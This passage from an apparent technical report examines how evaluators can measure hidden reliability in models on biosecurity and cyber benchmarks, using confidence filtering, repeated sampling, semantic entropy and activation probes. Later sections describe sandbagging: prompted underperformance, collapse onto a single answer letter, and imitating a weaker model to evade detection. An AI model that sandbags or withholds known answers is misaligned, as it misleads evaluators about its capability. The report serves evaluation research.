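In their September 2026 audit of a model that writes no text, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares withheld the 40% of questions with the lowest confidence on all ten of their datasets, including WMDP-Bio. Nobody had suppressed the model's confidence, so the results show how useful a working confidence signal is, but not how much of that signal an evaluator could recover from a model with flattened confidence.

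| Questions | Number | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on the 60% kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 85.2% | 97.1% | 0.855 |
| WMDP-Bio, paraphrased | 811 | 80.1% | 93.8% | 0.823 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 73.0% | 89.8% | 0.824 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 63.4% | 78.9% | 0.774 |
| LAB-Bench, sequences | 600 | 61.8% | 82.5% | 0.861 |
| LAB-Bench, protocols | 108 | 53.7% | 60.0% | 0.620 |
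| LAB-Bench, cloning | 32 | 46.9% | 57.9% | 0.671 |
| LAB-Bench, literature | 199 | 40.2% | 47.9% | 0.656 |
| LAB-Bench, databases | 520 | 39.8% | 46.8% | 0.653 |
| LAB-Bench, supplements | 82 | 36.6% | 42.9% | 0.709 |

On WMDP-Bio, withholding 40% of the questions lowered the error rate from 14.8% to 2.9%, so the withheld questions contained about 88% of the errors. The share was about 65% on WMDP-Cyber and 48% on LAB-Bench protocols. Withholding questions at random would have caught about 40% of the errors, so on the protocol questions the signal was only slightly better than that.

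Most of the LAB-Bench results are weaker for two reasons. The signal ranks answers less well there, with an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.71 on five of the six tasks, and the model gave fewer right answers. It got only 36.6% of the questions on supplementary material right, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised accuracy above 61% on the 60% of answers kept. The cloning and supplementary-material results also come from few questions.

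A weaker signal can still make a large difference when a task requires several correct answers. If a task needed five independent answers as accurate as those on WMDP-Bio, selection would raise the chance of getting all five right from 45% to 86%, less than a twofold increase. At the WMDP-Cyber figures, the chance would triple, from 10% to 31%. This is only an illustration, because benchmark questions are not steps in a procedure. Ho and Berg (2025) observe in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

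A misuser would also have trouble knowing how far to trust the remaining answers. When the model gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on WMDP-Bio and 7.5% of the time on WMDP-Cyber. On LAB-Bench literature questions, it was wrong 38.1% of the time, although only 21 answers reached that level and the 95% interval runs from 21% to 59%. The auditors conclude that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not hold on another. Someone without an answer key could therefore rank a model's answers without knowing whether the best were 97% or 60% accurate.

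### How LAB-Bench scores a model that hedges

LAB-Bench lets a model decline a question by choosing an "insufficient information" option. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, an implementation in an open library of evaluation code, reports accuracy over all questions, along with coverage and precision, which treat a question as unanswered if the model chose that option. Hence

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}$$

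A model can therefore have low accuracy because its answers are often wrong or because it seldom answers. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports results for two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, averaged over four LAB-Bench tasks. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 35.1% and 35.2%, but Claude answered 56.7% of the questions with 59.6% precision, while GPT-4o answered 70.2% with 49.0% precision. An evaluator comparing only accuracy would have thought them equally useful, although a smaller share of Claude's answers were wrong.

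The same research tested GPT-4o with a tool that searches the biology literature. On database questions, its precision rose from 42.8% to 53.8%, but its coverage fell from 46.7% to 32.9% and its accuracy from 20.0% to 17.7%. These changes cannot be attributed to selectivity alone, because the tool also gave the model new evidence and the runs with it used only the public part of the benchmark, about 80% of the questions.

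Training a model to hedge on hazardous subjects could have a much larger effect. In the worked example, the scores depend on which questions the model declines.

| Questions declined | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The 50 with low signal | 50% | 92% | 46% |
| 50 at random | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All but 10 with high signal | 10% | 92% | 9% |

In the last row, the model answers few questions and gets almost all of those right, but it scores only 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Unlike flattening a stated percentage, this kind of hedging lowers measured accuracy, whether or not it is intentional.

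A score lowered in this way could falsely reassure an evaluator. Ho and Berg regard poor benchmark performance as a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and strong performance as ambiguous. The first inference fails if the model can produce the correct answers but withholds them. In the company reports they reviewed in mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

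An evaluator can test for hedging by repeating the questions a model declined, this time without the option to decline. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with true/false logic questions in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. When they added an "Unknown" option, three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When they removed it and repeated the declined questions, about 66% of the answers were right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about a third of the answers they had withheld.

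The option itself seems to have caused much of this abstention, because an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". The models' explanations did not help identify this cause. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanations attributed it to the questions being unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time.

On questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect. Some models abstain too rarely. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the right answer from clinical questions and offered an "insufficient information" option, which a Llama model chose in 15.6% of cases and a Mistral model in 23.8%. Low coverage on hazardous questions would therefore be more suspicious in a model that rarely declined comparable harmless ones. The two sets of questions also have to involve the same type of task, because some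 questions cannot be answered without looking something up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage, for instance, was 25.4% on LAB-Bench database questions and 76.2% on sequence questions.

Open refusals lower scores in the same way. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, which covers a newer version of the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 28.6% on a set of 14 cloning questions and declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. The model therefore answered four of the eight or nine questions it attempted correctly, or about half. The sample is tiny, but an evaluator would judge the model quite differently depending on which figure they saw. Evaluators can see an explicit refusal in the transcript, but they may mistake "insufficient information" for an honest admission of ignorance.

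### When flat confidence hides little

Flattening a model's stated confidence cannot lower its score on a forced-choice test, which counts only right answers. But an evaluator can still go wrong by assuming that the average accuracy, 60% in the worked example, is the best precision a misuser could obtain. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by looking for a latent confidence signal or by assuming that a misuser has one.

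Flat stated confidence also hides less when a model is nearly always right. At 98% accuracy per step, a five-step procedure succeeds about 90% of the time without any selection. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models are close to the ceiling on several parts of LAB-Bench, but that their accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the harder tasks in the new version. Selection can help more on those tasks, provided that some signal still ranks the answers.

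How hard an answer is to check matters more than either of these factors. Someone who asks a model for code can run it, and the result is a better guide than any stated confidence. Suppose a user can test the five-step procedure only once it is finished, and each attempt uses fresh, independent answers. At 60% accuracy per step, the user needs about 13 attempts on average. With five high-signal steps, the average is about 1.5.

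| Time for one attempt | At 60% accuracy per step | At 92% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | About two hours | About 15 minutes |
| Two weeks | About six months | About three weeks |

The signal saves an afternoon at most if each test takes ten minutes, but it could determine whether the user finishes or gives up if each takes two weeks. A user who can test each step separately gains less from the signal, needing about eight tests at 60% accuracy and between five and six at 92%. The risk of an underestimate is therefore greatest when checking is slow or expensive and errors become visible only at the end.

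Biology includes both kinds of work. Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that grade some answers, for instance by simulating a laboratory reaction with the DNA fragments a model designed. A user with similar software would have little need for a confidence signal on those tasks. But the researchers note that the outcomes of real research can be ambiguous, or hard or even impossible to verify. A simulation also does not test whether someone can carry out the work.

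The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how slow physical checking can be. It ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. In the molecular cloning task, participants could submit a few samples a day for DNA sequencing and received results within 24 hours. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those with only the internet, but requested the correct ones at similar rates. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer. A signal identifying doubtful recommendations could have saved these participants a lot of laboratory time, although the trial did not test one.

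### Evidence from human trials

No human trial appears to have directly tested whether better calibration amplifies misuse. Such a trial would give two groups the same answers to hazardous questions but show one group an informative confidence signal and the other a flat one. Neither of the large biology trials varied the models' confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues warn that calibrated confidence could help attackers, but their warning rests on argument rather than experimental results.

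The online biology trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that novices have trouble selecting answers. Of the participants with access to models, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Their own confidence was a poor guide to accuracy: when they reported being 100% sure, their average score was about 45%, compared with about 35% for participants without models. A reliable signal of which answers were correct might have helped them.

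In the same trial, however, the best model working alone scored 60.5% on the LAB-Bench questions, while participants using models scored 42.2%. On a set of molecular biology questions, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to perform better. On these tasks, a novice might have gained more by accepting all of the best model's answers than by trying to pick out the correct ones, so the participants' lower scores alone don't show that missing confidence information held them back.

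The researchers also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This protection only works if the user cannot tell which answers are wrong. A latent confidence signal could weaken it, but would not necessarily do so. For example, if a model gave the same false answer every time, the answer would look reliable to anyone measuring output consistency.

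Experiments on harmless tasks have found mixed effects from showing people a model's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which showing confidence helped people adjust their trust but did not by itself improve joint decisions. In its own experiment, people made better decisions when the researchers adjusted a calibrated model using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. It also cites medical research in which confidence scores made diagnoses more accurate.

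People can fail to use even a plainly stated accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time and then saw its answers, but their own accuracy was only 49.8%. Explanations from the AI made them more confident but no more accurate.

Feedback may let people use a distorted signal. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were right and learned the outcome after each judgment. In one condition the AI's confidence was suitably scaled, and the best policy was to trust answers with stated confidence above 50%. In another it was inflated, and the best cut-off was 75%. An ideal observer who knew the right cut-off would have judged 97% of the answers correctly in either condition. If the AI had stated 50% confidence in every answer, people would have had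 nothing to learn from its confidence, however much feedback they received. Slow laboratory work also rarely provides such immediate feedback.

These experiments test whether people act on a confidence score they can see, but a misuser could have software discard the low-signal answers before anyone read them, as the auditors did with the least confident 40%. People's weak response to displayed confidence is therefore not strong evidence against amplification. The user would still have to carry out the remaining instructions. In the laboratory trial, only 4 of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks, so more precise answers might not have been enough.

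## Estimating reliability from repeated answers

Software needs a signal of reliability to discard a model's doubtful answers, and repetition is the easiest one to obtain. A model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 is more likely to be right than one that gives seven different answers, though sometimes only slightly. Anyone who can query the model can measure this without its weights, activations or stated confidence. An evaluator can therefore use repeated answers to estimate how much information about reliability is missing when a model reports 50% confidence in every answer.

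### The procedure

The evaluator asks each question $n$ times in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot influence the next. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, must be above zero, because at zero a model gives nearly the same reply every time. The evaluator then groups answers that mean the same thing, which is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free text, a common rule is to group two answers if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. This rule works better for short answers than long ones, since two laboratory protocols can agree on nine steps but differ on a critical tenth.

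Suppose the largest group holds $m$ answers, and the answer key shows that $c$ of the $n$ answers are right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{m}{n}$$

Agreement is a simple measure of output consistency and needs no answer key. A misuser has no key, so the evaluator wants to know how much agreement alone would reveal. To find out, the evaluator takes a subset of questions with known answers and fits a curve that converts agreement, $C$, into the chance that the most common answer is right. One standard choice is the logistic curve:

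$$\Pr(\text{most common answer is right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bC)}}$$

The evaluator first fits $a$ and $b$. If $b$ is close to zero, agreement does not predict accuracy. After the fit, the evaluator applies the curve to topics left out of it and computes ECE and AUROC on them. Holding out random questions from the same topics would be an easier but less useful test, because a curve that works for one hazardous subject may fail for another.

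### How many samples are enough

If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy over $n$ independent answers is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is about 0.11 for 20 answers and 0.05 for 100. An evaluator who sees 10 right answers out of 20 therefore knows only that the true rate is probably between about 0.3 and 0.7. Agreement is also biased upward. If a model guesses at random among four options, the largest group in 20 guesses will contain about seven on average, so agreement will be roughly 0.37 instead of 0.25. Because this bias depends on $n$, the evaluator should use the same $n$ when fitting the curve and when testing it.

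*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) checks this noise without extra queries. It splits each question's 20 answers into two halves, estimates accuracy from the first half, and compares that estimate with the second half after subtracting the second half's sampling noise.

Sampling more answers per question improves the estimate for each question much more than it improves the average over a subject. Suppose a model averages 60% on 100 questions, and its true accuracy varies between questions with a variance of 0.10. The standard error of the average is 0.049 with one answer per question, 0.033 with 20 and 0.032 with 100. Beyond 20 answers, reducing the error much further requires more questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends resampling answers to reduce variance, and gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which allow for results that are not independent.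 An evaluator who treated 20 answers to each of 100 questions as 2,000 independent results would report far too small a margin of error.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement depends only on the largest group. Semantic entropy uses all of them. If the $k$ groups hold $n_1, \dots, n_k$ answers, the version based on counts is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_j}{n}$$

The entropy is zero when all $n$ answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every answer has a different meaning. Lower entropy should mean a more reliable answer.

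A variant uses token probabilities. Instead of counting the answers in a group $s_j$, the evaluator adds up the probabilities $P(d)$ that the model assigned to each response $d$ in it, and divides by the total for all sampled responses:

$$P(s_j) \approx \frac{\sum_{d \in s_j} P(d)}{\sum_{d} P(d)}$$

These shares replace $n_j/n$ in the formula for $H$. This variant gets more information from each sample, but many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities it needs.

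With few samples, the count version makes a model look more certain than it is, because rare answers may not turn up. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found this underestimate of uncertainty at the usual sample size of ten and corrected for it with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If many groups contain a single answer, there are probably groups that have not appeared yet. On a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83 across five models. These were ordinary models with no suppression, and the reference value was itself an estimate, made from token probabilities and 100 samples.

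Token probabilities can also be useless. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) compared the top token probability of a small base model, Llama-3.2-3B, with its correctness on mathematics problems. Over 2,000 samples, the correlation was 0.035 (p = 0.114), which is indistinguishable from zero. Cataneo concludes that token probabilities carry no useful signal in models of this size, but one model and one dataset cannot establish that. Yaldiz and colleagues found with other models that a final answer can have a probability close to 1 simply because the preceding reasoning led to it. An evaluator who gets a null result from token probabilities should still try counting answers.

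### Majority vote and pass@k

A user who asks a question repeatedly could take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. Alternatively, a user who has some way of testing answers could try them until one works. The usual measure for that case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. With $c$ right answers among $n$ samples, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

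The table gives these measures for four invented questions, each asked 20 times.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers, by group | Accuracy | Agreement | Majority answer | Semantic entropy | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4, 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Right | 0.80 | Over 0.99 |
| B | 6 | 12, 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| C | 6 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Right | 1.57 | 0.87 |
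| D | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The model answers both B and C correctly 30% of the time. Its errors on B concentrate on one wrong answer, which wins the vote, while its errors on C are scattered, so the right answer wins with only six votes. Someone who can test answers would do equally well on both questions, but someone relying on the vote would get B wrong. Pass@k is therefore the relevant measure for code that a user can run. Majority accuracy is the relevant measure for advice that a user has to take on trust, because a high pass@k is no evidence that the user could tell which answer was right.

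Question D is the worst case for anyone using agreement. All 20 answers are the same and all are wrong.

### Repeated attempts at agentic tasks

The method also works for agentic tasks, with one change. Runs are hard to group because two of them can reach the same result through different commands. But these tasks often come with a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, so the evaluator can use the success rate over repeated attempts instead of grouping them.

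Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three open models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks and asked each model beforehand for its probability of success. The results below are for the easier of two task sets and measure ordinary overconfidence, not suppressed confidence.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on at least one of 32 | Stated probability minus true rate |
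|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 38 points |

On one task from the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Someone with only the stated figures would have expected the same success rate from both.

A user can get Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 42% to 85% only if they can recognize a successful attempt. When the researchers asked models to pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B itself chose a successful one for 54.2% of tasks and GLM-5.2 did so for 64.6%. Someone misusing the model without a reliable test would therefore fall well short of the 85% pass@32 figure.

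Agentic attempts are expensive, so evaluators will often be able to run only a few. With 32 attempts per task, the standard error of each task's estimated success rate can be as high as 0.09. Even a model that fails all 32 could have a true success rate as high as 9%, at 95% confidence.

### How much labelled data the method needs

Writing an answer key for hazardous questions takes expert time, but estimating a model's average accuracy doesn't require many labelled questions. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) estimated three models' accuracy on seven ordinary multiple-choice tasks from small random samples and compared the estimates with accuracy on the remaining questions. The table shows the average error.

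| Labelled questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.137 |
| 16 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

From four questions upwards, the error roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples, as expected when the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The researchers also estimated accuracy without labels, using the average probability the model gave to its chosen option. This estimate was off by 0.328 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.235 for Qwen3-4B, so four labelled questions gave a more accurate estimate for these two models. For Qwen3.5-4B it was off by 0.059, a smaller error than with 16 labelled questions.

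Fitting a curve from confidence to accuracy takes more labels than estimating an average. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels each fitting method needed to reduce a commercial model's calibration error by at least 35%. Temperature scaling, which has one adjustable constant, needed 10 labelled questions for each type of question. The two-parameter logistic curve needed 20. Using the observed accuracy in each confidence bin took 40, and isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls, took 80. With 320 questions per type, the logistic curve reduced the error to 0.046, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.078. The study adjusted confidence scores the model already supplied, so the numbers could differ for agreement between repeated answers. Testing the fitted curve also takes labels, usually more than fitting it, because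 an AUROC from 100 questions is still imprecise.

When an evaluator lacks labels, the majority answer is an unreliable substitute. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this substitution with a method that estimates a model's confidence from a store of its earlier graded attempts. When the grades came from majority votes, the store recorded confident failures as successes. On questions where the majority was wrong, estimated confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with real grades. A language model judging answers without the answer key did much better, agreeing with the true grade 91.1% of the time. That result comes from ordinary reasoning tasks, and a judge may be less accurate on specialized hazardous subjects.

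Mistakes in the answer key can also distort the results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer that automatic grading had marked wrong. Four of these answers from one model and three from the other were right. A right answer that the key marks wrong looks exactly like a confident error, and when a model makes only about ten errors, a few of these can change the conclusion.

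### How well agreement tracks accuracy

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Ding put each question to the model 50 times. The rank correlation between agreement among the answers and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The study used ordinary models and harmless questions.

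The largest model's repeated answers agreed the most, but filtering by agreement improved its accuracy the least. Its majority answers to the science questions were 48% accurate. Keeping only questions with at least 80% agreement retained 77% of them and raised accuracy to 52%. For the mid-sized version, prompted to reason step by step, the same threshold retained 59% of questions and raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. A smaller check on three Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the science questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

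One possible explanation, which Ding does not test, is that post-training concentrates a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Whatever the cause, an evaluator has to fit the relation between agreement and accuracy separately for each model under test, even when the models belong to the same family.

Agreement is still useful for deciding how many answers to sample for each question. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus emerged used an average of 19.8 answers per question instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer.

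### The order of the answer options

On multiple-choice questions, a model's repeated answers can agree because of an option's position rather than its content. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested this in their audit of a model that writes no text. They sent every WMDP-Cyber question with its four options in four different orders, and also sent each question four times unchanged. The answer changed at least once for 37.4% of questions across the four orders, compared with 9.2% across the identical calls. On WMDP-Bio, the figures were 10.6% and 2.4%.

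Despite this instability, overall accuracy on WMDP-Cyber varied by only 0.8 percentage points between the four orders, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. When the auditors averaged the option probabilities over the four orders, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, from 63.3% to 67.1%. A majority vote over the four orders reached 65.2%. Averaging four identical calls raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from random variation. On WMDP-Bio, where most answers were already stable, averaging over orders made no clear difference.

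On WMDP-Cyber, unstable answers were also wrong more often than stable ones (62.5% against 21.3%). Part of this gap arises because a model can be consistently right in only one way but wrong in several, so even a simulated model with no preference for any position showed a gap, which was larger. Instability can therefore help identify doubtful answers, but the gap does not show that sensitivity to order causes the errors.

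The audited model makes a single pass for each question and has no temperature setting, so identical calls vary less than they would for a model that generates text. But Ding found position effects in text-generating models too. With 48 science questions in three different orders, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%.

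To reduce the effect of option order without running more queries, an evaluator can ask a four-option question five times in each of four orders, instead of 20 times in one order, and measure agreement on the content of the chosen option. If the interface returns a probability for each option, averaging those probabilities should work better than counting votes.

### Consistent error

The method fails mainly when the model repeats the same error every time, as on question D. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions, requesting an answer and a confidence for each, then drew three more answers per question. On the 99 questions they kept after checking the answer key, DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight. All three extra answers repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's cases and two of Sonnet's.

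| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of three-sample agreement | Highest AUROC agreement could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.88 |

The last column follows from the definition of AUROC. A wrong answer with unanimous support has the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it. If a share $u$ of the errors are unanimous, then

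$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

For DeepSeek, $u$ is 4/9 and the limit is 0.78, almost exactly what the agreement scores achieved. No other way of converting the same scores into confidence could have done better while still treating higher agreement as a sign of accuracy. More samples would help only if some of them disagreed with a previously unanimous answer.

Stated confidence was a much better signal than agreement here, but nothing had suppressed it. If these models had stated the same confidence for every answer, a user who could see only their text would have lost that signal and might have had to rely on agreement. The comparison also rests on just 17 errors, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement.

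Drawing more samples does not remove the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for four models on two datasets. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

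This limitation follows from what semantic entropy measures. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that has learned something false gives a wrong answer that isn't arbitrary. Li, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* that accuracy over repeated samples misses a model's persistent belief in false information. Their alternative also accounts for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model abstains.

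Asking a second model may expose some consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's results on harder questions are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences for particular options would predict. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys.

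On hazardous subjects, a model's consistent errors affect the evaluator and the misuser alike. Agreement among repeated answers therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the precision available to someone who can only query the model, but it may underestimate what someone with access to the model's activations could achieve.

### When the model suppresses its answers as well

Repeated sampling measures how reliable a model's answers are, but not how good they could be. If the model is sandbagging, every sample comes from the suppressed behaviour, so the measured accuracy understates the model's ability however many samples are taken. Sampling can still sometimes expose the suppression, if the suppression pushes the score below chance.

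Clinicians look for below-chance scores in people who may be faking memory loss or impaired senses. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* explains that a person who guesses on a symptom validity test has a 50% chance of getting each question right. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guessed would average 25 right answers and score 14 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A score that low would suggest that the model was avoiding answers it knew, although unusually tempting wrong options could also cause an honest model to score that low.

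The test misses many people who fake an impairment, because a substantial proportion deliberately answer at random and so score near chance (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). A model could also deliberately answer at random.

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried the test on three small language models in the pilot study *Below-Chance Blindness*. The models answered ten-option questions in four academic subjects, with and without an instruction to underperform. Under the instruction, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance (10%), and the lowest score was 15.6%. But when told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4%. At least two of the models could avoid right answers, but they did not do so when given only a general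 instruction to do badly.

Llama-3-8B underperformed differently, by favouring the options labelled E and F. The pilot used a fixed order of options, so its result could have reflected how the questions were written. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) repeated the test with rotated options. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although the content at E had changed every time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly.

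Under the instruction, the normalized entropy of Llama's chosen letters fell from 0.972 to 0.681, where 1 means that a model uses all ten letters equally. It hardly changed for the other two models, which largely ignored the instruction. The main planned test was ambiguous. Llama had to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but did so on 37.3%. Llama clearly preferred certain positions over the whole set of questions, but this preference did not determine each answer.

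This behaviour could badly mislead an evaluator who relies on agreement between answers. A model that nearly always picks E will appear highly consistent if the options stay in one order. Spreading the samples over several orders exposes the problem, because the model keeps picking the same letter while the answer under that letter changes.

An answer pattern can collapse in this way and still contain information. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two Llama models six different instructions to underperform. Under an ordinary sandbagging instruction, the models' answers concentrated on one letter, but they still did better on questions they found easier when answering honestly. The correlation between difficulty and correctness was about −0.37. Under an instruction to identify the right answer and then choose another,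 one model picked the letter I for 99.9% of questions. Its accuracy was 9.9%, which looks like ignorance. All of these tests used small models and explicit instructions, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier model trained to sandbag would behave.

Other checks look for odd patterns of success, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that a test of this kind caught models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly. A model can also defeat checks based on its scores and answer patterns by imitating the answers of a weaker model. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious should therefore still treat accuracy over repeated answers as a lower limit on what the model knows. The evaluator should also try to bring out any hidden ability before using agreement among the answers to estimate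 how precisely the model could help a misuser.

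## Reading correctness from internal activations

A model that makes the same mistake every time looks reliable to anyone who can only query it. But an evaluator with access to its activations can train a correctness probe, which uses them to predict whether each answer is right. Developers, evaluators working inside a developer's systems and anyone running an open-weight model have this access, but someone using the model through a chat window doesn't.

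### Building a correctness probe

The evaluator puts questions with known answers to the model and marks each reply right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). For each reply, the evaluator also records the activation $h$, a list of several thousand numbers, at one layer and one token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

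Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalizes confident mistakes, and the last term penalizes large weights. Without the last term, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred labels perfectly and learn nothing that holds for new questions.

Complex probes seldom do better than simple ones when there are few labels. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for five open models on 600 questions per domain and tested them on another 400. Simple probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in every domain. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that two-layer networks did no better than linear probes.

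The evaluator chooses a layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes on validation questions that are in neither the training set nor the final test. The best layers tend to be in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Sarfati and colleagues found the strongest signal in layers 19 to 24 of a 36-layer forecasting model. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of questions about company filings, Wang (2026) chose in advance a layer two-thirds of the way through each of three models. The resulting AUROC was at most 0.013 lower than at the best layer.

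The probe's output usually needs rescaling before anyone can treat it as a probability. Platt scaling takes the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and fits two constants on fresh labelled questions:

$$p' = \sigma(as + c)$$

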